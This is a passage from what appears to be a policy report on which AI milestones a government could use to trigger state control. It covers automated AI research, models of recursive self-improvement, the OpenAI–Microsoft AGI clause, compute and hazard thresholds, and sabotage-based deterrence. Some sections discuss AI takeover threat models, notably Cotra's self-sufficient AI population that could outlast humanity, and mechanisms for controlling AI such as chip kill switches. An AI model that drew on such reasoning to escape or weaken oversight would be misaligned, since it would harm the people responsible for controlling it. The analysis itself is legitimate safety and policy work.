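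Some scores even fall as models improve. Zvi reports that, with a shortcut removed, scores on TASTE, Anthropic's benchmark of judgement in AI safety research, have declined over time, in some cases to below chance. He suggests the answer key may partly reflect Anthropic's opinions about research, in which case a low score would show disagreement rather than a lack of ability.

Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, and developers can now measure it within a single occupation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 69 per cent for communication,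 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for research infrastructure. These are the company's own estimates, and the kinds of task may differ in length, but the rates vary so widely that an average would describe little of the work accurately.

Learning from experience is another weak point. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a July test in which models played a complex board game repeatedly and seemed to struggle to improve with practice. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 two months later suggests that this weakness may not last, although working out the rules of a short game is easier than getting better at a long one.

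The models at the top of the general rankings also fell short at ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute expects of its employees. In a similar trial in METR's November update, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said the results did not surprise him.

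A threshold based on long programming tasks would therefore have caught systems in 2026 that a threshold based on research judgement would have missed. The programming test is more relevant to a government worried about cyberattacks. A government worried about a system that could run a research laboratory without people needs the judgement test, which is harder to build and depends on experts who may disagree about the answers.

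## The case that a discrete milestone still matters

Some researchers accept that nobody will be able to name the day AGI arrived, but still expect particular events in AI development to be abrupt and have very large consequences. A government could watch for one of those events instead of AGI. The candidate with the best argument is the point at which AI systems can do AI research without people, because better software could then produce better software without new staff.

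### Naming the event

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that people should stop using the term AGI, which she calls a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, when AI meant programs that filtered spam or read postcodes, systems were so far from AGI that its exact definition didn't matter. Today's systems satisfy some definitions and fall far short of others, so one speaker may mean o3 with a web browser while another means an AI that could run a civilisation.

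Toner blames jaggedness. If AI abilities had risen together, from mouse to chimpanzee to human, a system would have met all the definitions at about the same time. Because they rise unevenly, years could separate one definition from the next. She advises people who expect a sudden change to name the event that would cause it, and she gives four examples:

- Full automation of AI research and development could cause an intelligence explosion.
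- AI as adaptable as a human could cause massive, permanent job losses.
- Self-sufficient AI would no longer need people for energy or chips, and could therefore dispense with them.
- Conscious AI, or AI that mattered morally for some other reason, should change how people treat it.

These would be different problems for a government. The first would concern its security agencies almost at once, and the second would concern its labour ministry. The fourth has little to do with capability, though it might make a state's ownership of the system morally questionable.

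### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project builds its forecasts around a series of discrete milestones. An early one is the automated coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI developer. The group expects systems that can also take over the research to come later, because it thinks choosing experiments will be harder to automate than programming them. That order fits the 2026 tests, in which models did much better at programming than at research judgement.

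This milestone concerns one occupation at a handful of companies, so an inspector could ask whether the company still needed its engineers. The share of code that AI writes would be a misleading measure. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, but The Decoder reports that human review of it has become the bottleneck. OpenAI's agents would clearly have failed the test in October 2026, because they did so badly at writing the code that runs finished models.

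### A self-sufficient AI population

Cotra proposed a much more demanding milestone in January 2026, after Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI. She disagreed, noting that the model could not yet run a profitable vending machine, but she did not find the argument over the word very interesting. She suggested asking when there would be a completely self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems that, with their chips, power stations, factories and robots, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

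Cotra chose self-sufficiency as her test because she studies whether AI could take over the world. AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would soon lose power and shut down. To keep running, they would have to repair buildings and power lines, mine quartz, make chips from it, and eventually invent replacements for materials that ran out. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

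The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability, because an AI that could run a power station is not self-sufficient while people still run every power station. Cotra considers this an advantage. She expects the companies that make AI and chips to automate their own work within a couple of years of having the necessary technology. She also expects an ambiguous period in which people still do a few jobs and nobody is sure how easily AI could replace them.

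The milestone would come far too late to serve as a trigger for state control, and Cotra herself warns against waiting for it before taking precautions. A government that kept its AGI in a sealed facility would prevent the milestone, at least until it gave the AGI control of mines and factories. The milestone is more useful for planning, because it can help a government identify which kinds of automation it should be slowest to permit.

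### Learning like a person

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC-AGI tests, separates intelligence from skill. With enough training data, developers can make a system skilled at a particular task, so a high score on familiar problems is weak evidence of intelligence. A child who plays decent chess after ten games has shown more intelligence in this sense than a program that needed a million. Toner's collection of definitions gives his definition of AGI as a system that can "efficiently acquire new skills outside of its training data".

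A system that met this standard would be important because an employer could train it on the job instead of waiting for a developer to prepare it. Testers could apply the standard by comparing how much experience people and machines need to reach the same level. But efficiency comes in degrees, and the standard does not specify how many kinds of skill a system has to learn. ARC Prize was not persuaded that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, even though it scored nearly perfectly on Chollet's own games with the right supporting software.

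Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, expects a much sharper transition to AGI. He doubts that language models will ever become AGI and thinks a different kind of algorithm, closer to the one the human cortex uses to learn, is still to come. In *Foom & Doom*, a pair of essays from 2025, he guessed that turning such a system into a superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research after it first did anything impressive. He also expects the system to need far less compute than today's models.

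If Byrnes is right, AI does have a sharp and highly consequential threshold, but a government would struggle to act on it. A small team might cross it before officials had heard of the project. Chip counts and benchmark trends would give little warning because they track language models. The brain is good evidence that an efficient learning algorithm is possible, but it can't be used to predict when somebody will find one or how quickly the first working version could improve.

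### When AI does the research

The argument about automated research doesn't need a new kind of algorithm. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A halves the compute needed for a given capability. Two numbers determine how fast it grows. The return to research effort, λ, is the benefit of more work: doubling the effort multiplies the pace of improvement by 2^λ. The other number, β, measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. Together they give

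growth rate of A = constant × (research effort)^λ / A^β

While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose instead that AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so effort is proportional to A. The formula becomes

growth rate of A = k·A^(λ − β)

where k is a constant. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results for β = 1 if the first doubling takes six months.

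| Return to effort (λ) | Each doubling takes | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% less time than the last | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 1.0 | The same time | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 15% more time than the last | 21 months | 10 years |

Only the difference between λ and β affects how the length of one doubling compares with the next, so λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 would give the same result as the first row. In that row the doublings shorten so quickly that A would become infinite in just under four years, so the formula must stop applying before then. In the last row progress continues but gets steadily slower.

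λ might rise gradually, for instance as AI researchers got better at dividing up their work. A small, smooth change would then move the world from one kind of future to the other. This is the best reply to the claim that AI has no thresholds, because it doesn't depend on a definition of intelligence or on a leap in any model's ability.

A government would find it hard to see the change happen. Ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, take 5.2 years at λ = 0.99 and 4.8 years at λ = 1.01. The two futures are on opposite sides of the line, but they reach that point less than four months apart. The difference becomes obvious only when λ is far from the line or after many more doublings.

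*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) generalises this model. It defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. This occurs if a 1 per cent rise in A raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1 per cent, counting every route by which better software helps researchers. If the effect is smaller, progress fizzles out. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect of past discoveries has been well below that threshold, so steady progress has needed more and more researchers.

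### Full automation and runaway growth

People often conflate two milestones in the model: AI taking over the last of the research, and progress beginning to speed itself up. Full automation could greatly accelerate progress even if growth never ran away. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, an unsigned blog post, summarises a calculation in which the feedback is only 0.7, where anything above 1 would produce a runaway loop. In that calculation, the first year after full automation still brings 3.5 years' worth of progress with no extra compute, though the figure rests on one author's guesses about the other inputs.

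The last step to full automation matters so much because human working time then no longer limits how fast a job can be done. If AI does 90 per cent of a job instantly, people still need their usual time for the remaining 10 per cent, so the whole job goes at most ten times as fast. At 99 per cent, it goes at most a hundred times as fast.

Full automation is still an imperfect trigger. Research could accelerate substantially before then, and METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for overlooking this possibility in its February risk report. Research could also be fully automated and then slow down because ideas became harder to find. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that he ignored the possibility of such a slowdown.

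### Limits from compute and experiments

The formula assumes that λ and β stay constant and that researchers need only time to think. In practice AI researchers learn mostly by training models to see what works. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Ten times as many AI researchers on the same chips would spend much of their time waiting for results. Economists' estimates of how far extra thinking can replace experiments have been inconclusive.

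Some algorithmic improvements help only in larger training runs. If all of them did, a developer that stopped adding chips would eventually stop improving its models, however clever its automated researchers were. Other improvements have a ceiling. Code that uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. AI may also speed up only one part of the process. If two necessary steps each use half of the compute and AI can improve only one of them, reducing that step's compute to zero would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such effects to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while until it is limited by the part that AI can't improve.

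If experiments are the bottleneck in AI research, the side with the most chips will stay ahead, and export controls become more valuable. If they aren't, a rival with a tenth of the chips could start its own acceleration soon after the leader. A government could not easily find out which was true until one developer had automated its research.

Better AI also brings in revenue that buys more chips, which creates a separate feedback loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy in which AI did all software research and 5 per cent of the research in other sectors. Growth in the simulation became infinite within six years. A sealed national project would lose most of this feedback loop because it would have no customers.

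### What the developers report

The evidence on how much AI research is already automated comes mainly from the companies doing it. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 (close collaboration) or above, and none was at AL5.

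Anthropic derived these figures from Slack messages and other internal records. It has an interest in a high number, which advertises Claude and supports its chief executive's call for a slower pace. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) notes that this call came days before the figures were released. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks other developers could produce the same measure and have outsiders validate it. That would help, because outsiders currently cannot check the 26 per cent figure.

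Even an accurate figure would not measure how much faster research goes. If the work that Claude led used to fill 26 per cent of people's hours and now took them no time, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain from that work would be smaller because people spend time supervising it.

Anthropic has also said it found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. METR later estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up, but with a confidence interval that extends well above twofold. A faster pace would not prove that automated research was the cause, because new training methods and more compute can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's index sped up in 2024, before coding agents were in common use.

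In the same month as the index, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September. OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company chose the goal, the definition and the measurements. According to its data for the previous six months, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

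In a second report in November, OpenAI estimated that its agents' unaided success rate had risen between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the gain may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026). OpenAI's researchers also credited people with all the main ideas in GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights.

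That last change may be more important than the success rates, because the automated coder lacks ideas. Anthropic has similarly reported that in April 2026 its Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the previous year's models. But these comparisons are small and self-reported. One OpenAI researcher still thought people had better ideas, but had no confidence that this would last.

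So far, agents' activity has grown much faster than the pace of progress. By October, each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays every day, 11 times as much as in May. According to a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's own version of Epoch's capabilities index had risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17 per cent faster than the 14 points a year in Epoch's estimate. The comparison is a little unfair, because most of that period came before the surge in agent use, and research done in October may not improve a released model until the following year.

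### Has progress become self-sustaining?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close the industry was to a self-sustaining acceleration. Their lead author works at METR, which does not sell AI models, and most of their inputs came from Epoch AI and other outside researchers. The main exception is the gain in engineers' productivity, which Anthropic reported. They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been growing about threefold a year, so that doubling research effort doubles efficiency (a return to research of 1). They also estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch's index. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15 per cent per point.

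To find the actual figure, the paper compares Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025 and scored 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9 per cent a point, well short of 15 per cent. The fourfold estimate is very likely too high, according to the paper, and a twofold gain would be only about 4 per cent a point.

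The gap between 9 and 15 makes the result look more robust than it is. The sixfold yearly rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 would lower the threshold to about 9 per cent, and a tenfold rate, which the paper also cites, would lower it to about 7. But developers have been putting more compute into automated research, and faster growth in effort would raise the threshold again. Cunningham and colleagues also think the benefit per point has been increasing. Their calculation is therefore fairly good evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun by mid-2026, and much weaker evidence about 2027. In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's authors said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

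The paper also considers a narrower possibility, in which AI becomes very good at tasks that a computer can check, including improving algorithms, but remains mediocre at everything else. Software research would accelerate while most of the economy changed slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. A security agency would still have reason to worry, because cyberattack is one of the tasks a computer can easily check.

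### The sceptics' reply

Narayanan and Kapoor note in AI Snake Oil that AI already automated a significant part of AI research in 2025 without causing runaway self-improvement. They expect bottlenecks to keep slowing the process by which AI speeds up AI research. Developers need data from people and from real-world interaction, computation costs money, and researchers tend to herd around popular ideas and neglect the ones that would produce a breakthrough. Automated researchers trained on the same papers might herd even more.

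Nathan Lambert, who works on open language models, makes a similar case in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He accepts that models will become central to their own development but expects friction at each stage. The more agents a company runs, the more they repeat each other's work, so he thinks progress will be closer to linear than exponential. Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, also pointed to data and compute as obstacles after Anthropic published an essay on the subject in June, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

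The growth model can accommodate these objections fairly easily. Repetition and herding lower λ, while data and experiments are inputs that the simple version omits. The disagreement is therefore largely about quantities that developers could measure, which is an advantage over arguments about what AGI means. This also gives practical value to Narayanan and Kapoor's concession that society needs early warning of recursive self-improvement.

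A warning system would need a precise definition of what it was meant to detect. METR notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any help that AI gives to AI research, others to mean growth faster than exponential, and others to mean fully autonomous development. It has already happened under the first definition, but had not happened under the last as of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term because of this ambiguity.

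*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) suggests a better measure, which is whether each system helps produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, and whether this continues over several generations. The speed of progress alone can mislead, because a company that adds enough agents and chips may progress faster even as each improvement takes more resources. An early-warning system would therefore need records of the people, compute and agent hours behind each advance. Developers publish very little of this, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much developers spend running automated researchers.

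### The milestones as triggers

| Milestone | Sharp? | Recognisable in time? | Consequential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Fairly, though people may go on reviewing code | Yes, with access to the developer | Moderately, if people must still choose the research |
| Full automation of AI research | Fairly, once the last human tasks are few | Yes, with access, but hardly from outside | Probably very, even without runaway growth |
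| Self-sustaining acceleration | Yes in the model, but blurred in the data | Perhaps only after several doublings | Very, until a bottleneck stops it |
| Chollet's efficient learner | No, efficiency comes in degrees | Partly, through tests on unfamiliar tasks | Very, as employers adopt it |
| Self-sufficient AI population | No, Cotra expects an ambiguous period | Too late for a government seeking control | Extremely |
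| Byrnes's new kind of system | Yes, if he is right | Probably not | Extremely |

Full automation of AI research looks like the most usable milestone. It involves only a few companies and one kind of work, and it would probably happen inside a developer before the public saw the resulting model. An inspector could ask how much the research would slow if the human researchers stopped work for a month, and that question has a meaningful answer even if nobody agrees on whether the system is intelligent.

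The developer's staff would know that the research no longer needed people long before a government relying on benchmarks did. They might also have reasons to keep it quiet, since admitting it could bring a seizure order. Officials would need their own access while people were still doing some of the work, both to establish a baseline and because research might accelerate before it was fully automated. They could then respond in stages, starting with better security when AI led most of the research and keeping harsher measures until they had measured a speed-up. If other developers were only months behind, a government that waited for full automation at the first company might have to take over several at once.

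## Where contracts, laws and states have drawn the line

Nobody has yet had to act on the full automation of AI research, but lawyers, legislators and AI companies have attached consequences to other thresholds, and have had to change some of those thresholds within a few years.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. It described an AGI as a system that could master a field as well as a world expert, and master more fields than any one person, combining the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. This description expressed an ambition, and a court could not have applied it as a definition.

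*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes an arrangement under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison cites a December 2024 press report that, under a 2023 agreement between the companies, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This definition still left room for dispute, because a system might be able to earn $100 billion years before it did so, and the companies could have ended up arguing over a forecast.

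Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early. The companies' new agreement that month required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration, and tied some of Microsoft's rights to dates rather than to a declaration. The table compares the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced with those it announced six months later.

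| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | Ended, though products normally still ship first on Microsoft's cloud |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | No change announced |
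| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The panel stopped OpenAI from deciding alone whether it had reached AGI, but the experts would have had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared AGI, so the company still controlled the timing. The October agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI independently. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before a declaration, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, a measurable limit that the companies might have to enforce during ordinary work. The thresholds were set well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

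In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, and Microsoft published the same list of terms. Willison infers from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder also reports this. The inference is safe for the payments, because their end date is fixed and a panel has nothing left to decide. It is less certain for the research methods, which neither company's list of new terms covers.

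The change came shortly before OpenAI's claim about GPT-6 Astra that September. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel, and large payments would have depended on its verdict. The panel would have had to judge a model whose ARC-AGI-3 score depended heavily on its supporting software.

Two companies that mainly wanted predictable payments could replace AGI with a date in their contract. A government could not do the same, because a fixed date such as 2030 would not tell it when a dangerous system will exist. It also could not rely on developers to declare AGI. OpenAI could gain from a declaration under the old clause, but a developer that expected one to bring state control would avoid making it. If officials wanted to use an expert panel, they would need the power to convene it themselves and to give it access to unreleased models.

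### Compute thresholds

Governments have mostly drawn the line by the amount of computation used to train a model, which developers can calculate in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its developer has to publish information about the model and report serious safety incidents, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million also have to publish a safety framework. President Biden's 2023 executive order also used 10²⁶ FLOP, but set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

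A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 8,000 years to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and 25,000 such chips would take about four months. A project of that size is hard to hide from the company that sells the chips. The threshold is also easy to apply before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model.

But the capability developers can get from a given amount of compute keeps changing. If better algorithms cut the compute an ability requires between threefold and 16-fold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP when a law passes will take only 10²⁵ within ten months to about two years. A fixed threshold therefore misses a growing number of capable models. It also catches a growing number of unremarkable ones, because developers keep buying chips and 10²⁶ FLOP becomes an ordinary amount. Legislators would have to lower the threshold to catch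 the capable models and raise it to exclude the unremarkable ones.

A measure of training compute also leaves out the computation a model does when people use it, which matters more for reasoning models. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum reasoning effort than at low effort. Its weights were the same, so a law that counts only training compute would treat the two settings identically.

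These weaknesses matter less when the threshold only triggers reporting, because a company loses some time if officials ask for a report on a harmless model but could lose its whole business if they seized the model. The EU also lets a developer argue that a model above the line does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the line as posing one.

### Hazard thresholds

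A hazard threshold depends on what a model can do in one dangerous field, regardless of how much compute went into it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets such thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented ones. For cyberattacks, Critical means roughly that a model with tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal. Under the framework, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a High model, and also while developing a Critical one.

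GPT-6 Astra reached Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's framework, for cyberattacks in September 2026, the month it went on sale. OpenAI's rules allow the company to sell a model at that level if it judges its safeguards sufficient. Reaching the level did not automatically trigger government intervention, although a jailbreak had been enough to do so in June. The framework defined what OpenAI's own staff had to do when a model crossed the threshold, but the government had not committed itself to any response.

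Using a hazard level as a trigger has the advantage of being close to the harm, but OpenAI's wording requires judgement about which systems are well defended and how many count as "many". The company also writes the definitions, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and can revise the framework. A government would need its own testers, and it would still miss dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

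Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that countries would pause their programmes when a model crossed a hazard threshold, because armies want many of the hazardous abilities. A general who learned that a model could break into defended networks might ask for more money to develop it. This is a serious problem for a treaty, but less of one for a government that wants sole possession, which could cite the hazard as a legal reason to take the system and then use it against others.

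### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre wants governments to prevent such systems, at least until people know how to control them, but a state that wanted to possess one could also use his definition as a trigger.

*Keep the Future Human* defines strong autonomy, strong generality and strong intelligence in its *Appendixes*. A system has strong autonomy if it can do complex, multi-step tasks without much human oversight, or if somebody could easily modify it to do so. Self-driving cars have this property, but GPT-4 does not. Strong generality means doing a wide range of tasks, including ones the system wasn't specifically trained for, and being able to learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, but AlphaFold does not. Strong intelligence means matching human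 experts at what the system does best and, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and o3 qualify, but GPT-4 does not. The developer's obligations grow with the number of these properties the system has.

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
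| Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and a kill switch nobody can remove |
| Over either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

One cap limits the total compute behind any output to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the other limits a system's speed to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A system running at that speed would use 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months. The speed limit treats connected networks as a single system, so it would also restrict the large groups of cooperating copies that Bengio describes.

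Aguirre would enforce the caps through the chips. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, he describes security features that could make a chip report its location, block connections to chips outside an approved group, or stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing its permission. The United States would first ask its own companies to stop any training run that might exceed the cap, then negotiate with China and others. It could lift the pause if they refused to take similar steps. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would eventually oversee the limits.

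Aguirre bases his prohibition on compute because he argues that a prohibition needs as crisp a definition as possible. He uses the three properties in rules for managing powerful systems, which can tolerate grey areas. He concedes that no existing definition would make everyone agree on whether AGI exists. Until regulators are ready, he would rely largely on liability law. A company whose system combined all three properties would have to pay for any harm the system caused, even if nobody could prove negligence, and executives could face criminal penalties for gross misconduct. A developer could escape this strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

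Strict liability gives a developer near the boundary a good reason to stay away from it, even if nobody has located it in advance. It helps a government that wants to secure the weights much less, because courts award damages only after the harm.

The definitions also produce odd results. Aguirre counts MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and video games without being given the rules, as strong in both generality and intelligence. It would need registration and audits, although few officials would worry about it. The leading models of late 2026 could do programming tasks that take people many hours and answer expert questions in many fields. A regulator could reasonably call them strong in all three properties already, while a company could reasonably object that they still failed at ordinary office work.

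Aguirre would still allow what he calls Tool AI, which has one or two of the properties. In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he also accepts that developers could combine several tools into a system that is highly general and capable as a whole, provided people strictly controlled it. Inspectors enforcing that condition would have to examine the whole arrangement, including the people who approve the system's actions.

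His way of counting compute closes one gap in existing thresholds by including, in a distilled model's total, the compute used to train the larger model whose answers it learned from. This works when one company owns both models. But a developer that had copied Claude through fraudulent accounts would not know Anthropic's total and would have a strong reason not to report the copying.

Better algorithms would also weaken the caps, as Aguirre admits. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, regulators would have to lower the training cap to about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years to keep blocking that capability, which is half the amount at which the EU begins to presume a systemic risk. He says the caps could buy valuable time, a more modest and more plausible claim than permanent containment.

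### Deterrence by sabotage

All these rules apply to developers whom a government can inspect or fine. A rival state is harder to control. Hendrycks and colleagues propose to restrain rivals with a threat. If one country came close to superintelligence, others would try to stop the project before it succeeded, because they would fear that the country might use the system to dominate them or might lose control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

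The threatened measures escalate in stages. A state would first spy on the project, then sabotage it covertly, for instance through an insider who spoiled training runs. It could then launch overt cyberattacks on the data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb them. A government that expected this would give up pursuing superintelligence alone. To reduce the risk of war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain these stages to each other beforehand, build data centres far from cities and accept some inspection. If MAIM worked as they intend, it would rule out the most ambitious version of the controlled-AI scenario, since no state could safely hold a decisive system by itself.

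Under MAIM, a rival has to act before the system is finished, on evidence that a project is getting too close, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everybody can recognise. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* criticises the proposal because its red lines are unclear and nobody can monitor them. It also questions whether sabotage could stop a rival's progress, and predicts that the enormous stakes and uncertainty will make each side's calculations volatile. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that the proposal underestimates how hard it is for countries to observe each other's progress. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining escalation thresholds among the "wicked" problems in their field.

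Sabotage works best during training, but that is also when the attacker has the least evidence of what the model will be able to do, so an early attack may bomb ordinary commercial computers. If the attacker waits for proof, training may already be over and the owner may have stored copies of the weights elsewhere. Destroying one data centre may then only slow the project down.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to have stabilising measures ready. This prediction is convincing, because frightened governments can make threats without a precise line, but it does not show that the threats would prevent a race. An unclear line can deter a cautious state, which will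 stay well away from it, but it is unlikely to deter a government that thinks its own project is still harmless or cannot tell how advanced its companies' AI is.

### What one state can see of another

Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst who did his research while at RAND, calls the difficulty "threshold observability" in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. After the first Soviet bomb test in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters. Evidence from a secret foreign programme gets little better than this, yet some senior officials in Washington refused to believe that the American monopoly had ended until other intelligence confirmed it.

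Rehman expects no equivalent of the filters for the first superintelligence. Neither side is likely to have intelligence showing when the other has crossed the threshold or when AI systems have begun to improve themselves, and he thinks people will only gradually accept that it has happened. He cites Washington's surprise at DeepSeek's inexpensive models, and at the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957, as evidence that states misjudge each other's technology. Satellite photographs of a data centre and estimates of its electricity use reveal the size of a project but very little about what its models can do.

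The American government may not know what AI systems American companies have. Cold War arms control relied on detailed knowledge of each side's arsenal, and Rehman worries that important military technology could now develop without the state's knowledge. He discusses a proposal by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre for security partnerships, in which companies would give the government more information about frontier models and faster access to them. In return, the companies might receive intelligence about foreign adversaries or the use of federal sites with enough power for large data centres. This would help the government recognise important advances at home without having to take over a company.

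Rehman also suggests that Washington may need to declare some private laboratories off limits in a conflict. That would undermine MAIM, which works only if laboratories remain vulnerable to attack. A credible US security guarantee would remove the threat that was supposed to restrain developers. Strong protection against theft creates a related problem, because a site that met RAND's SL5 standard would be much harder to spy on. A rival would have to guess what was inside and might overestimate the danger.

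### The triggers compared

| Trigger | Is it sharp? | Can outsiders see it? | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI declaration checked by experts | No, it depends on their judgement | Only after the developer declares it | Too late, if a declaration would bring state control |
| Training compute | Yes | Partly, from chips and electricity use | Too early for inefficient models, too late for efficient ones |
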